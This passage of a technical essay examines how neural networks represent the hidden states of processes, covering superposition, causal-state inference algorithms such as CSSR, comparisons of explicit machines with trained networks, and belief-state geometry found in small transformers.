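f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The activation is the sum of the features that are present. We read a feature by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the products. If the total is negative, we set it to 0.

| Features present | Activation | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
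|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a feature exactly when it is the only one present. When two are present, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel and the result is the same as if none were. If each feature is present one time in twenty, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 0.7 per cent of cases, so the network gains a third feature with few errors. But the individual units are hard to interpret. The first unit is 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for the other two, and the second is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3. Units that respond to several features in this way are called polysemantic.

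Polysemantic units, which respond to more than one feature, are common in language models, but they are weak evidence for superposition because a rotation also produces them. With two features in two dimensions, a 45-degree rotation makes both units respond to both features, even though there are enough dimensions for each feature to have its own. A rotation also preserves all the information, whereas superposition makes some combinations of features permanently indistinguishable.

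Barez and colleagues support the superposition hypothesis with methods, such as sparse autoencoders, that decompose activations into far more directions than there are dimensions. Many of these directions respond to a single concept more consistently than units do, and changing some of them changes the model's behaviour. But they also note that these methods can find interpretable directions even without superposition, and that Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic units can arise even when there are enough units for every feature. Other researchers have found information that a set of straight directions doesn't capture well. Barez and colleagues conclude in their survey that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, which seems right on this evidence.

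### The same picture from different networks

The examples so far are hand-made, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks produced by two real search procedures. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's position as input and returning the pixel's colour. The possible inputs form a grid, so a hidden unit's activations over all inputs also form a picture, which shows everything the unit does.

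The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm then varied the networks that had produced the chosen images. Kumar and colleagues took the networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple and rewrote them in ordinary layers without changing the computation. They then trained networks with the same layered architecture from random weights, using 100,000 steps of gradient descent, to reproduce each image at 256 by 256 pixels. The trained networks produced images that looked the same as the originals.

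The networks differed greatly inside. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and only 24 units show a pattern that no earlier layer contains. In the trained network, the two halves match only at the output. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made it wink. In the trained network, such changes smeared the image without any recognisable effect. They call the trained network's organisation *fractured*, because it handles one regularity in several disconnected places, and *entangled*, because things that ought to be independent affect each other. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce this kind of organisation, possibly in large language models as well.

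Varying the weights tests more than the choice of coordinates. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) distinguishes representations that produce the same outputs from those that also respond the same way to interventions. It locates fracture in the cases where the outputs match but the responses don't. If two networks differ only in their coordinates, every change to one has a counterpart in the other with the same effect. The clock code for the Even Process and the one-unit network differ in more than coordinates, because flipping only the clock bit corrupts the stored parity, and the one-unit network has no corresponding bit.

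The trained skull network might still be orderly in coordinates that nobody has tried. Kumar and colleagues looked at each layer along its directions of greatest variation and found it only slightly tidier. They also changed weights along random directions, which again distorted the trained skull and left the evolved one recognisable. But random directions would probably miss a good direction if there were only a few, and neither check covers curved maps, such as the XOR in the clock code. Because the evolved networks use an unusual mix of activation functions, Kumar and colleagues also retrained with plain ReLU units, and the disorder remained.

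The choice of pictures is a more serious problem. Visitors to Picbreeder kept images whose variants they found interesting, so they indirectly selected networks in which small changes have recognisable effects. Each target picture was also the output of a tidy network, so a tidy solution was certain to exist. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence limited for this reason. Nobody knows whether a photograph, let alone the text of the internet, has an equally tidy solution.

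Later experiments suggest that gradient descent can produce at least partly ordered hidden units. Do and colleagues got such units when they kept the evolved network's sparse wiring and retrained the other weights. In another experiment they repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left more symmetric patterns. Networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods scored zero on their measure, the share of weights that one can change slightly while the picture stays recognisable. A vision-language model judged what was recognisable, so the scores depend on a second network, and a high score doesn't prove that a person can follow the computation. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for activations that are hard for a separate network to compress. Their network drew a nearly identical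 butterfly with more regular hidden patterns.

Evolution doesn't guarantee an orderly network either. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced bloated networks when aimed at a fixed target picture. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's visitors with vision-language models. Its skull network was less fractured than the gradient-trained one, but it had no weights that neatly controlled a mouth or an eye.

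Differences in internal organisation can matter even when the outputs agree. Lehman and Stanley built a network by hand for the function |x|, as the sum of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and trained others of the same size on examples. They then retrained both kinds on positive inputs only, moving the slope in small steps from 1 to 0.25 and back, twenty times. On negative inputs, the hand-built network stayed much closer to the original function than the trained ones did. But when the new target was a sawtooth, which doesn't share the symmetry of |x|, the hand-built network did worse. A tidy internal code can also be the wrong one, because, as they point out, several tidy solutions can fit the same data. Between −1 and 1, for example, |x| is also one period of a triangle wave.

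The evidence from large language models is thin. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong in all three when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. They acknowledge that one general procedure may have replaced several special ones, or that the special ones may now have covered more cases, and outputs alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

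### What a perfect predictor must contain

Unlike the argument so far, the refinement theorem gives a reason not to call the hidden state "baffling". It shows that if a recurrent network's activation predicts every future as well as the whole past does, some function g maps that activation to the causal state. A network trained only to predict the next symbol meets this condition if it gets every next-symbol probability right. This is because the probability of a whole future is the product of its next-symbol probabilities, and the network computes each of these from its current activation and the earlier symbols in that future.

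In the Even Process, g is easy to write down for all three codes. It is h itself in the one-unit network, a − 0.4 in the second network, and the XOR of q and c in the third. The causal states are there every time, and what a reader lacks is the map to them. One can even build the map without understanding any unit, by running the network forward from two activations and comparing the probabilities it gives to every continuation. If they all agree, the two activations stand for the same causal state. (In practice one has to stop at some finite length.)

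This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because g may be very complicated. A device that stores the entire input also satisfies the theorem. Its memory determines the causal state, but g has to count the 1s to find it. So recovering the states from a network's activations with a decoder is little evidence that the network computed them, unless the decoder is simple.

The network's own readout helps somewhat. In the second network, the readout is −4a − 8b − 8.8, which shows what combination of the two activations matters for the next symbol. It needn't show anything about later symbols. In the XOR stream of the first section, for example, several causal states give the same probabilities for the next bit, so a linear readout of the next bit can't distinguish them.

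In a transformer, the hidden state to which the theorem applies is the whole collection of vectors at all positions so far, because later positions can look back at earlier ones. The final vector at a single position may encode only the next symbol's probabilities. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, nevertheless found that in small transformers trained on artificial processes, a linear map from the residual stream recovers the information needed for optimal prediction. In those processes, the next symbol's probabilities already reveal that information, so training on next-symbol prediction required it. The theorem doesn't require the map to be linear, so its linearity is an empirical finding about trained networks.

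### Imperfect predictors

Real networks don't predict optimally. Marzen and Crutchfield point out that a network with one memory unit could predict the Even Process optimally, yet the larger networks they trained did slightly worse. When a network's predictions are suboptimal, its activation may not determine the causal state. The extra prediction error equals the information about the future that the causal state holds and the activation lacks. A small extra error therefore means that little predictive information is missing, but the activation may still fail to distinguish many causal states.

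In the Even Process the two limits are close together. If a network predicts from the long-run odds whenever it loses the parity, losing it at every step raises the error by about 0.25 bits per symbol. A network whose error is 0.01 bits above the minimum could therefore be losing it on at most about 4 per cent of steps. The limits are far apart in the previous section's turnstile process, which has infinitely many causal states. A network that merges all counts of nine or more 1s since the last 0 cannot tell infinitely many of those states apart, yet its error rises by only about a millionth of a bit per symbol, which would take millions of test symbols to detect. A low error therefore shows that the network probably makes the distinctions that come up often and matter to prediction, but it may miss states that are rare or nearly equivalent.

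The information an imperfect network leaves out can also follow a pattern. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on processes whose parts were not quite independent. Early in training, the networks represented the parts as if they were independent and lost some accuracy as a result. A less accurate network may therefore be simpler to describe than the process it was trained on.

However badly a recurrent network predicts the data, the argument holds exactly for the process defined by the network's own next-symbol probabilities, because the network predicts that process perfectly. Its activation therefore always determines that process's causal state, though the process may have infinitely many such states. Anyone who wants to know what the network will do, rather than what the data would do, needs exactly these states.

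## Inferring explicit models from data, and tests against networks

The theorems on causal states assume exact probabilities, but an analyst usually has only a finite record of symbols. In such a record, the counts of the symbols that follow two pasts will rarely be identical, even if both pasts belong to the same causal state, so the analyst needs a way to decide which differences are just noise. In 2002, Shalizi and colleagues built an algorithm to do this, called Causal-State Splitting Reconstruction (CSSR).

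### Splitting one state into several

CSSR begins with a single state, which assumes that the past makes no difference. It then examines longer and longer endings of the past and adds a state only when the existing ones don't fit the data. The user chooses Lmax, the length of the longest ending to examine, and the significance level α, the chance that the statistical test separates two samples from the same distribution.

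For each ending, the algorithm counts which symbols came next. It lengthens an ending by one symbol at the far end, so that 0 becomes 00 or 10, and places each longer ending by these rules:

1. If its next-symbol frequencies match those of the state that holds the shorter ending, it joins that state.
2. If they don't match, it joins whichever other existing state matches best.
3. If no state matches, it starts a new one.

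The algorithm stops lengthening the endings when they reach length Lmax. It then removes the states to which the process never returns. Finally, it enforces unifilarity by splitting any state in which two endings lead to different states on the same symbol, and it repeats this check until no state needs splitting.

The XOR stream from the first section shows why this last stage is necessary. The three rules use only the next symbol, so with long enough endings they would stop at three groups, "next is 0", "next is 1" and "could be either", which don't form a machine that a reader can follow. Enforcing unifilarity splits the "could be either" group according to whether the triple is about to start, has started with a 0 or has started with a 1, which gives the correct five states.

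Testing only the next symbol is enough because a unifilar machine that predicts it correctly can update its state and predict again, for any number of steps. This leaves far fewer probabilities to estimate. Older algorithms started with every past as its own state and merged those with similar futures. For two symbols and futures of length three, Shalizi and colleagues count 256 probabilities per past under that approach, against 4 for CSSR. The merging algorithms could also return machines that weren't unifilar and so couldn't be correct.

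### The Even Process, step by step

Shalizi and colleagues ran CSSR on 10,000 simulated symbols of the Even Process, with Lmax = 3 and α = 0.01. The table shows the main steps, where W to Z label the states that the algorithm creates.

| Ending of the past | Times a 1 came next | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6,687 of 9,996 | 0.669 | first state, W |
| 0 | 1,655 of 3,309 | 0.500 | new state, Y |
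| 1 | 5,032 of 6,687 | 0.752 | new state, X |
| 00 | 818 of 1,654 | 0.495 | joins Y |
| 10 | 837 of 1,655 | 0.506 | joins Y |
| 01 | 1,655 of 1,655 | 1.000 | new state, Z |
| 11 | 3,378 of 5,032 | 0.671 | joins W |
| 011 | 841 of 1,655 | 0.508 | joins Y |
| 111 | 2,537 of 3,378 | 0.751 | joins X |

The other endings of length three cause no splits. A 1 follows 000, 100 and 110 about half the time, so they join Y. A 1 always follows 001 and 101, so they join Z. The ending 010 never occurs.

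W and X contain only the empty ending and endings made entirely of 1s. As shown earlier, the even state has probability 2/3 or 1/2 after such pasts, so the next symbol is a 1 with probability 2/3 or 3/4, respectively. The measured shares of 0.669, 0.752, 0.671 and 0.751 are close to these values. Once a 0 has occurred, the process never returns to either W or X, so CSSR removes both.

That leaves Y and Z, the even and odd states of the true machine. The algorithm estimates that Y emits a 0 with probability 0.497, where the true value is 0.5, and that Z always emits a 1. (One step of the example takes more than three symbols to justify. The past 0111 belongs in Z, but its last three symbols are 111, which on their own put it in X. The worked example places it correctly.)

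CSSR was not programmed to look for parity. A more common technique, the variable-length Markov model, also uses longer endings when the data require them, but it gives every state exactly one ending. For the Even Process it needs separate states for 0, 01, 011, 0111 and so on, and each increase in the maximum length adds another. At length ten it has eleven states where CSSR has two, and it still can't predict what follows a longer run of 1s. Both models are explicit, but only the smaller one makes it easy to see that runs of 1s must have even length.

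### What the convergence proof covers

Shalizi and colleagues prove that the probability of inferring the wrong set of states goes to zero as the record grows. They make three assumptions:

- The same past gives the same predictions at all times.
- The process has finitely many causal states.
- Every causal state contains at least one finite ending, and Lmax is long enough to include it.

The proof starts with a single ending that fixes the causal state. Each time it occurs, the next symbol is an independent draw from the same distribution. For any set of symbols, Chernoff's inequality bounds the chance that the observed frequency after n draws is off by u or more, at 2e^(−2nu²). The total error, summed over all k symbols, is twice the largest error for any set, so a total error of t needs some set to be off by t/2. There are 2^k sets, which gives

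P(total error ≥ t) ≤ 2^(k+1) × e^(−nt²/2).

(The paper prints 8 in place of the 1/2 in the exponent, which can't be right. A single toss of a fair coin always has a total error of 1, and the printed formula gives that event a probability below 0.3 per cent. The correction changes the constant but not the exponential form.)

With two symbols, this bound requires an ending to occur about 1,340 times before both estimated probabilities are within 0.05 of the truth with 99 per cent confidence. The bound is crude, and fewer occurrences usually suffice. As the counts grow, the estimates for endings in the same state converge while those for different states remain different, so the test eventually makes every decision correctly. If the first stage sorts the pasts correctly by next symbol, the unifilarity stage makes no errors.

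The probability that CSSR returns a wrong structure falls exponentially as data accumulate, so it almost surely does so only finitely many times. The typical error in the transition probabilities shrinks more slowly, as 1/√N for a record of N symbols, so halving it takes four times the data.

Simulations of the Even Process are consistent with this. Shalizi and colleagues ran 30 independent simulations at each sequence length N, from 100 to a million symbols, with α = 0.001. CSSR never found the right machine from 100 symbols and found it only occasionally from 1,000. With longer sequences and Lmax of at least 3, the prediction error fell as 1/√N, as expected.

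### Cost and failure

Counting takes one pass through the record. After that, the algorithm works only with the counts, and in the worst case its running time is of order

k^(2Lmax+1) + N.

The worst-case running time therefore grows linearly with the length of the record, as a power of the alphabet size, and exponentially with the length of the endings. For two symbols and Lmax = 10, the first term is about two million, which is trivial for a computer. This worst case assumes that nearly every ending gets its own state, and real runs are much faster.

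The amount of data is usually a tighter limit. The number of sequences of length L that a process typically produces grows as 2^(hL), where h is its entropy rate in bits, and each sequence has to occur often enough to estimate its probability. Shalizi and colleagues cite a theorem by Marton and Shields that these estimates fail to converge if L grows at least as fast as log₂N / h, where N is the number of symbols in the data. For 10,000 symbols of the Even Process, this limit is about 20, and doubling it requires squaring the amount of data.

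A user can therefore set Lmax too short or too long. If it is too short, some causal states can't be identified from any ending of up to Lmax symbols, and no method limited to those endings can recover the machine. If it is too long for the record, the frequencies after rare endings are mostly noise, the test splits states that belong together, and the unifilarity stage multiplies the error. With two symbols, there are 2,047 endings of up to ten symbols, so at α = 0.01 about 20 of them would fail a test by chance even if all came from the same distribution. A smaller α prevents some of these false splits but makes real differences harder to detect. CSSR also returns one machine without a confidence region, so the output alone doesn't show which states are doubtful.

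The proof doesn't apply to processes with infinitely many causal states. The turnstile log comes from such a process, because its causal state is the number of seconds since somebody last passed. The chance that someone passes in the next second is 0.45 after nine seconds and about 0.4545 after ten. Getting the two estimates two standard errors apart takes roughly 100,000 examples of each count. The count is at ten only 0.27 per cent of the time, so the log would have to run for more than a year to separate these two states, and longer still for the next pair. In practice the algorithm would merge the high counts, which loses almost no accuracy, as an earlier section showed. The resulting machine would be a good approximation and easy to read, but a reader might mistake its last state for a real feature of the turnstile.

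### Bayesian and kernel methods

Bayesian structural inference, which Strelioff and Crutchfield published in 2014, compares complete machines instead of building one by successive tests. The analyst lists candidate machines, gives each a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(machine | data) ∝ P(data | machine) × P(machine).

Unifilarity makes the middle term easy to calculate. Once the starting state is fixed, a sequence follows only one path through the machine, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along that path.

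This can take very little data. In the Even Process, keeping track of the state saves about a quarter of a bit per symbol, so on average each symbol multiplies the odds in favour of the two-state machine over a memoryless coin by about 2^0.25. After 100 symbols the odds have grown by a factor of about 37 million, which would outweigh any reasonable prior. Larger machines that can reproduce the right one's behaviour are harder to rule out, because they fit the data equally well and are penalised only for spreading their probability over more possible settings. Unlike CSSR, the method also gives probabilities for the alternatives. Its weakness is that the number of candidate machines grows very quickly with the number of states.

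Counting repeated pasts does not work for continuous data, because an exact real-valued past never occurs twice. Brodu and Crutchfield's kernel ε-machines replace exact matches with a measure of similarity. They represent each distribution over futures as a point in a space where similar distributions lie close together, and a causal state is one of these points. The states may form a continuous surface. The reader then gets coordinates on that surface instead of a list of states and arrows, so the model loses some of the readability of discrete ε-machines.

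### The rate-accuracy curve

To compare explicit machines with networks, Marzen and Crutchfield scored predictors by how often they guessed the next symbol correctly and by how much information the guesses carried. The second quantity is the *rate*. The *predictive rate-accuracy curve* gives the lowest rate at which any predictor can reach a given accuracy A:

R(A) = min I[S; G], subject to P(G = next symbol) ≥ A.

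Here S is the causal state, G is the guess, and I[S; G] is the information they share, in bits. The minimum is taken over every rule for choosing a guess from a state, including partly random rules. The definition uses the whole past, but the causal state can replace it, so a computer can find the exact curve for a small machine.

If the even state of an Even Process emits a 0 three times in four, the process spends 80 per cent of its time in the even state and 20 per cent in the odd one. A predictor that always guesses 0 is right 60 per cent of the time, and its guesses carry no information. The best predictor guesses 0 in the even state and 1 in the odd state, and is right 80 per cent of the time.

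| Accuracy | Lowest possible rate |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 bits |
| 70% | 0.21 bits |
| 80% | 0.72 bits |

A predictor can achieve half of the improvement with less than a third of the bits. It does so by guessing 1 about 8 per cent of the time in the even state and 66 per cent of the time in the odd state.

Marzen and Crutchfield deliberately measured only the number of bits needed to communicate the guess. For a binary process that is never more than one bit, even if the predictor needs ten thousand states to compute it, so a low rate in their tests doesn't mean the predictor is small or readable. One can define the same kind of curve with any summary of the past in place of the guess. The rate is then the memory that the predictor keeps, and the curve is close to the trade-off between memory and accuracy described in the first section.

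Their measure of accuracy also doesn't capture some of what a model has learned. In the ordinary Even Process, with a fair coin, always guessing 1 is right two times in three. The ideal predictor does no better, because it is always right in the odd state but right only half the time in the even state, whatever it guesses. Counting correct guesses therefore can't distinguish a model that has learned the parity from one that hasn't. The error in bits differs between the two by about a quarter of a bit per symbol.

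### Tests on machines with up to four states

Marzen and Crutchfield took binary ε-machines with at most four states from a published library and drew their transition probabilities at random. They generated 5,000 symbols from each machine, trained the predictors on the first half and tested them on the second. They compared three kinds of predictor:

- A *linear model* computes the odds of the next symbol from a weighted sum of the last few symbols.
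- A *reservoir computer* is a recurrent network whose internal weights stay at their random starting values. Training adjusts only the final readout.
- A *long short-term memory network* (LSTM) is a recurrent network with extra units, called gates, that control what it keeps and what it discards. Training adjusts all of its weights.

Their 2019 preprint and 2022 journal version report different results. The shortfall in the table is how far a predictor's accuracy falls below the best possible accuracy, as a percentage of that best possible accuracy. "Worst after tuning" means the largest shortfall on any machine when the number of units or the window length was set to its best value.

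| Predictor | Mean shortfall, 2019 | Mean shortfall, 2022 | Worst after tuning, 2019 | Worst after tuning, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.9% | 21.5% | 4.6% | 50% |
| Reservoir | 4.0% | 1.8% | 9.7% | 13.5% |
| Linear model | 6.5% | 4.2% | 27.3% | 25.5% |

In the 2019 preprint, the LSTM was slightly more accurate than the other two methods. In the 2022 journal version it was by far the least accurate, which Marzen and Crutchfield attribute to overfitting, meaning that it had learned chance patterns in the training half of the data. The journal version still contains sentences based on the earlier ranking, such as the claim that LSTMs outperform reservoirs. The preprint also gives two different numbers of machines, 1,388 and 1,755, and the journal version gives 798. The 2019 figures are best treated as superseded, and the ranking of the three methods as unsettled.

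The LSTMs lay closest to the rate-accuracy curve in 2022, with a mean distance of 0.8 per cent, against 2.0 for reservoirs and 4.5 for linear models. Marzen and Crutchfield call them excellent at extracting predictive features and leave the mechanism to future research. The LSTMs may simply have been making nearly constant guesses, since a predictor that always makes the same guess lies exactly on the curve, at a rate of zero. In the biased example above, such a predictor would have a distance of zero and a shortfall of 25 per cent, which resembles the reported pattern. The journal version also describes penalties on large weights, and strong penalties can push a network towards constant guesses. The averages don't show whether this happened, but a small distance from the curve is not by itself evidence that a network has learned much.

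The tests show the difference between what a network can represent and what training finds. For the three-state Neven Process, Marzen and Crutchfield wrote down a network with three units that tracks the state perfectly. None of the trained predictors exceeded about 97 per cent of the best possible accuracy, and the worst fell about 15 per cent short. How hard a process was to predict depended only weakly on its entropy rate and statistical complexity, which together explained between 13 and 19 per cent of the variation in the smallest shortfalls.

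### How far the comparison favours explicit models

Marzen and Crutchfield conclude that methods for inferring causal states have a place in a field that neural networks dominate. They say that Bayesian structural inference finds the right machine almost every time, with orders of magnitude less data than they gave the networks. But this result comes from the 2014 work, and they didn't run the method on their own test set.

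That matters because the claim can't hold for every machine in a random collection. Orders of magnitude fewer than 5,000 symbols means a few dozen. If a two-state machine's two probabilities are drawn independently and uniformly, they lie within 0.05 of each other about one time in ten. Detecting such a difference near one half takes around 800 visits to each state, so no method can reliably tell from a few dozen symbols that there are two states. Missing the second state would hardly hurt the predictions. The Bayesian method may well have beaten all three predictors on accuracy, but only a direct test could show by how much.

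The choice of test processes also favoured the explicit models. Every source was a small unifilar machine, which is what the Bayesian method searches for, whereas the networks had to learn from 2,500 symbols without that information. Marzen and Crutchfield describe this as the small-data limit. Their comparison included no transformers, and it can't show what happens when the source has thousands of states or none that anyone can list. It does support the narrower claim that when a process has few causal states and data are scarce, a method that assumes few states has a large advantage.

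### Learning predictive states with networks

Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026) combine the two approaches in *Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States*, using neural networks to learn the states themselves. Shalizi also co-wrote the 2000 claim. They call the states "predictive" rather than "causal" to avoid confusion with causation under intervention. They also allow a continuum of states, as long as p numbers are enough to specify each one. The turnstile process fits with p = 1, because a single number, the probability that the bar is locked, determines each of its causal states.

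Finding measurable quantities that distinguish any two states is difficult. Earlier methods required the user to choose features of the future, such as its mean and variance, and a poor choice could miss differences between states. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi choose the features at random. For each feature, they take a randomly weighted sum of the next few observations, add a random constant, and compute the cosine of the result. The expected value of that cosine, given the past, depends only on the current state.

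For the turnstile process, suppose the draw gives the feature cos(x), where x is the next symbol. The feature is 1 if x is 0 and about 0.540 if x is 1. With the symbols as in the section on causal states, its expected value is 0.540 right after a 0, 0.655 after a 0 and one 1, and 0.693 after a 0 and two 1s. Since the expected value rises with each additional 1, this feature alone identifies the state.

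In general one feature isn't enough, but Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi prove that 2p + 1 random features suffice with probability one. The reason is roughly geometric. A pair of different states has 2p degrees of freedom. Requiring a random feature to have the same expected value for both states removes one degree of freedom, so after 2p + 1 such requirements no pair is left. When p = 1, the states form a curve, which may well cross itself if drawn at random in a plane but generally won't in three dimensions.

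The theorem requires the set of possible states to be bounded, closed and describable by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. Different states must also give different distributions for the chosen stretch of the future, and those distributions must vary smoothly with the state.

The learning procedure first trains a recurrent network to read the sequence and predict the random features. The network minimises squared error, which is smallest on average when the prediction is the mean, so its output approaches the expected values that identify the state. A second network takes these values and returns a distribution for the next observation as a mixture of bell curves.

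This partly solves the problem from the previous section, where networks with identical predictions could have different activations. The hidden units of the recurrent network remain arbitrary, but once the random features are drawn, the correct output for each past is fixed. The outputs of two networks trained on the same features should therefore become more similar as the networks improve. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi suggest using these outputs to compare models or training runs. The output coordinates still don't have meanings a person would recognise. Someone who learns that the expected cosine of a random combination of future values is 0.3 knows exactly what was measured, but probably not what it implies about the process.

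### What the convergence rates promise

Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi also prove that the estimated distribution approaches the true one, and they give rates. Part of their bound on the error shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, as n^(−c), where n is the number of observations and

c = (κ/4) × min( η/(η + 4k + 2D), (2k + D + 3)/(10k + 5D + 3) ).

Here k is the number of random features, and D is the number of future values used to compute them. η measures how smooth the process's update rule is, and κ, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the second network responds to its input. The other part of the bound comes from the second network and can only make the guaranteed rate slower.

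For a state with one dimension, k = 3 is enough. If D = 1, η = 2 and κ = 1, then c = 1/32, and halving the bound takes 2³² (about four billion) times as much data. With an infinitely smooth update rule, it still takes about 38,000 times as much. A ten-dimensional state needs k = 21, and c falls from 1/32 to 1/176. The rates support the claim that processes with simpler states are easier to learn, but they are much too slow to explain why networks work with realistic amounts of data. They are upper bounds, so actual networks may do far better.

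The proofs also depend on many conditions, including that the influence of the past dies away exponentially, that the observations stay within fixed limits, and that their probability density is positive everywhere within those limits. Letters and words have no such density, so the rates don't cover text. The main result is for the second network evaluated at the true feature values, which nobody has in practice. The result for learned values assumes a bound for the recurrent network that Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi suspect is provable but leave for later.

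The experiments are small and meant as illustrations. On four artificial processes, with observations of three or ten dimensions, the method did about as well as a single network that sees a fixed window of recent observations. On recordings of one roundworm, with 41 measurements at each step and 3,395 steps after processing, it did much better than that network. Three features, the fewest they tried, worked best. They note that this is consistent with a state of very few dimensions, though fewer features are also easier to learn from a short record.

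### Which learning is better understood, and which scales

In 2000, Shalizi and Crutchfield wrote that the learning dynamics of ε-machines were less well understood than those of networks. At the time, there was no theory of errors for general processes. Within two years, CSSR filled much of that gap for processes with finitely many causal states. Its users know what kinds of mistakes it makes, how the chance of a mistake falls with more data, and how long a history suffix a given record can support. Shalizi and colleagues describe the algorithm as a dynamical system in the space of possible machines, where almost every path ends at the right structure and stays there. Along the way, the algorithm can infer too many states as well as too few.

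The network guarantees by Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi are weaker in one important way, because they concern the weights that minimise the training error and assume that someone has found them. In practice, an optimisation procedure such as gradient descent searches for these weights. The theorems don't show that it succeeds, and the LSTM results suggest that it may not. So for small discrete processes, the assertion of 2000 now looks wrong, or at least out of date, because we have a clearer account of how the explicit method learns than of how networks do. Outside that class, we don't have a satisfactory account for either, and the proofs for continuous states take most of their techniques from the theory of networks.

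CSSR scales poorly. With GPT-2's vocabulary and endings of only two entries, it could take on the order of 50,257⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, steps in the worst case. Far fewer sequences actually occur in text, but the amount of data still limits how long the sequences can be. If each entry carried 4 bits of real uncertainty and text met the theorem's conditions, a trillion entries would support sequences of about ten, and sequences of twenty would need a trillion times as much data. Many regularities in text, such as a name that recurs a page later, are much longer than that. Images are also difficult. If a picture is read as a sequence of pixels with 256 grey levels, endings of two pixels already give a worst case of about a trillion steps, and two neighbouring pixels reveal very little about a picture.

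Networks don't need these separate counts. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi keep this advantage by using networks to estimate the states. They suggest language modelling with large predictive-state models as future work.

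## Looking inside networks trained on processes whose states are known

Finding out what a neural network has learned requires examining its activations, which is easiest when the right answer is known beforehand. An analyst chooses a small source, works out the ideal states of its output, and trains a network to predict the next symbol from the symbols alone. The analyst then tests whether the network's activations contain those states.

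Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland examined recurrent networks trained on a known grammar in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (1989). When a network had only just enough hidden units for the task, its activations clustered by the states of the grammar. Larger networks that also tracked the path taken through the grammar performed just as well, which is consistent with the refinement theorem.

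Looking for clusters works when a grammar's symbols soon identify its state. If a source's symbols never identify its state with certainty, there can be infinitely many belief states, so the analyst has to look for the shape they form instead of a list of clusters.

### The belief states of a three-state source

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits its new state's symbol with probability 0.85 or each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

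An observer who knows these numbers can update a belief state after every symbol:

| Symbols seen so far | Belief in state A | Belief in state B | Belief in state C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The three probabilities sum to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. Seeing an A moves every belief into a smaller, distorted triangle towards corner A, and the other symbols do the same for their corners. Because this happens at every step, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern made of distorted copies of itself. Researchers can calculate this pattern before training a network, and few people would expect to find it there by chance.

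The network was a transformer with four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and room for ten symbols. That allows 88,572 different inputs. Shai and colleagues recorded the final residual stream a for these inputs and calculated the correct belief b for each. They then used ordinary linear regression to find the matrix W and the constants c that made

b ≈ Wa + c

as accurate as possible. When they plotted the fitted beliefs, the fractal appeared. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so a typical error in each probability was at most about 0.02.

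A regression that knows the target might find a fractal in almost anything, so they ran several controls:

- They repeated the fit at different points in training. The pattern emerged gradually, and the fit improved as the network's predictions did.
- They fitted the map on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the other 80 per cent. The error was similar.
- They shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal but broke its connection with the activations. The fit then placed every input near the centre of the triangle.

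The shuffled fit is strong evidence that the result isn't an artefact of the regression, because a map with fewer than 200 adjustable numbers can't fit 88,572 points to an arbitrary arrangement. The held-out test is weaker than it sounds. Inputs that share their last few symbols lead to nearly the same belief, so most test inputs closely resembled ones used in the fit.

### Does the network know more than the next symbol?

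For this source, the belief state and the next-symbol probabilities carry the same information. The transition probabilities above give

P(next symbol is A) = 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in A),

and the same formula holds for B and C. Anyone who knows the next-symbol probabilities can solve for the belief. Since the network learns to produce those probabilities, finding the belief in its last layer doesn't show that it represents anything beyond them. The fractal is a feature of good next-symbol predictions, too.

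Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second network on the XOR stream from the first section, in which every third bit is the XOR of the two random bits before it. An observer who starts without knowing where the triples begin can be in 36 different belief states, and many of these give the same probabilities for the next bit. A network that kept only the next-bit probabilities would merge the states that share them.

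The final layer did merge them, and no other single layer held all the beliefs. When the analysts joined the activations of all the layers into one long vector, a linear map recovered the 36 states. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the recovered points (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-bit predictions accounted for only 31 per cent.

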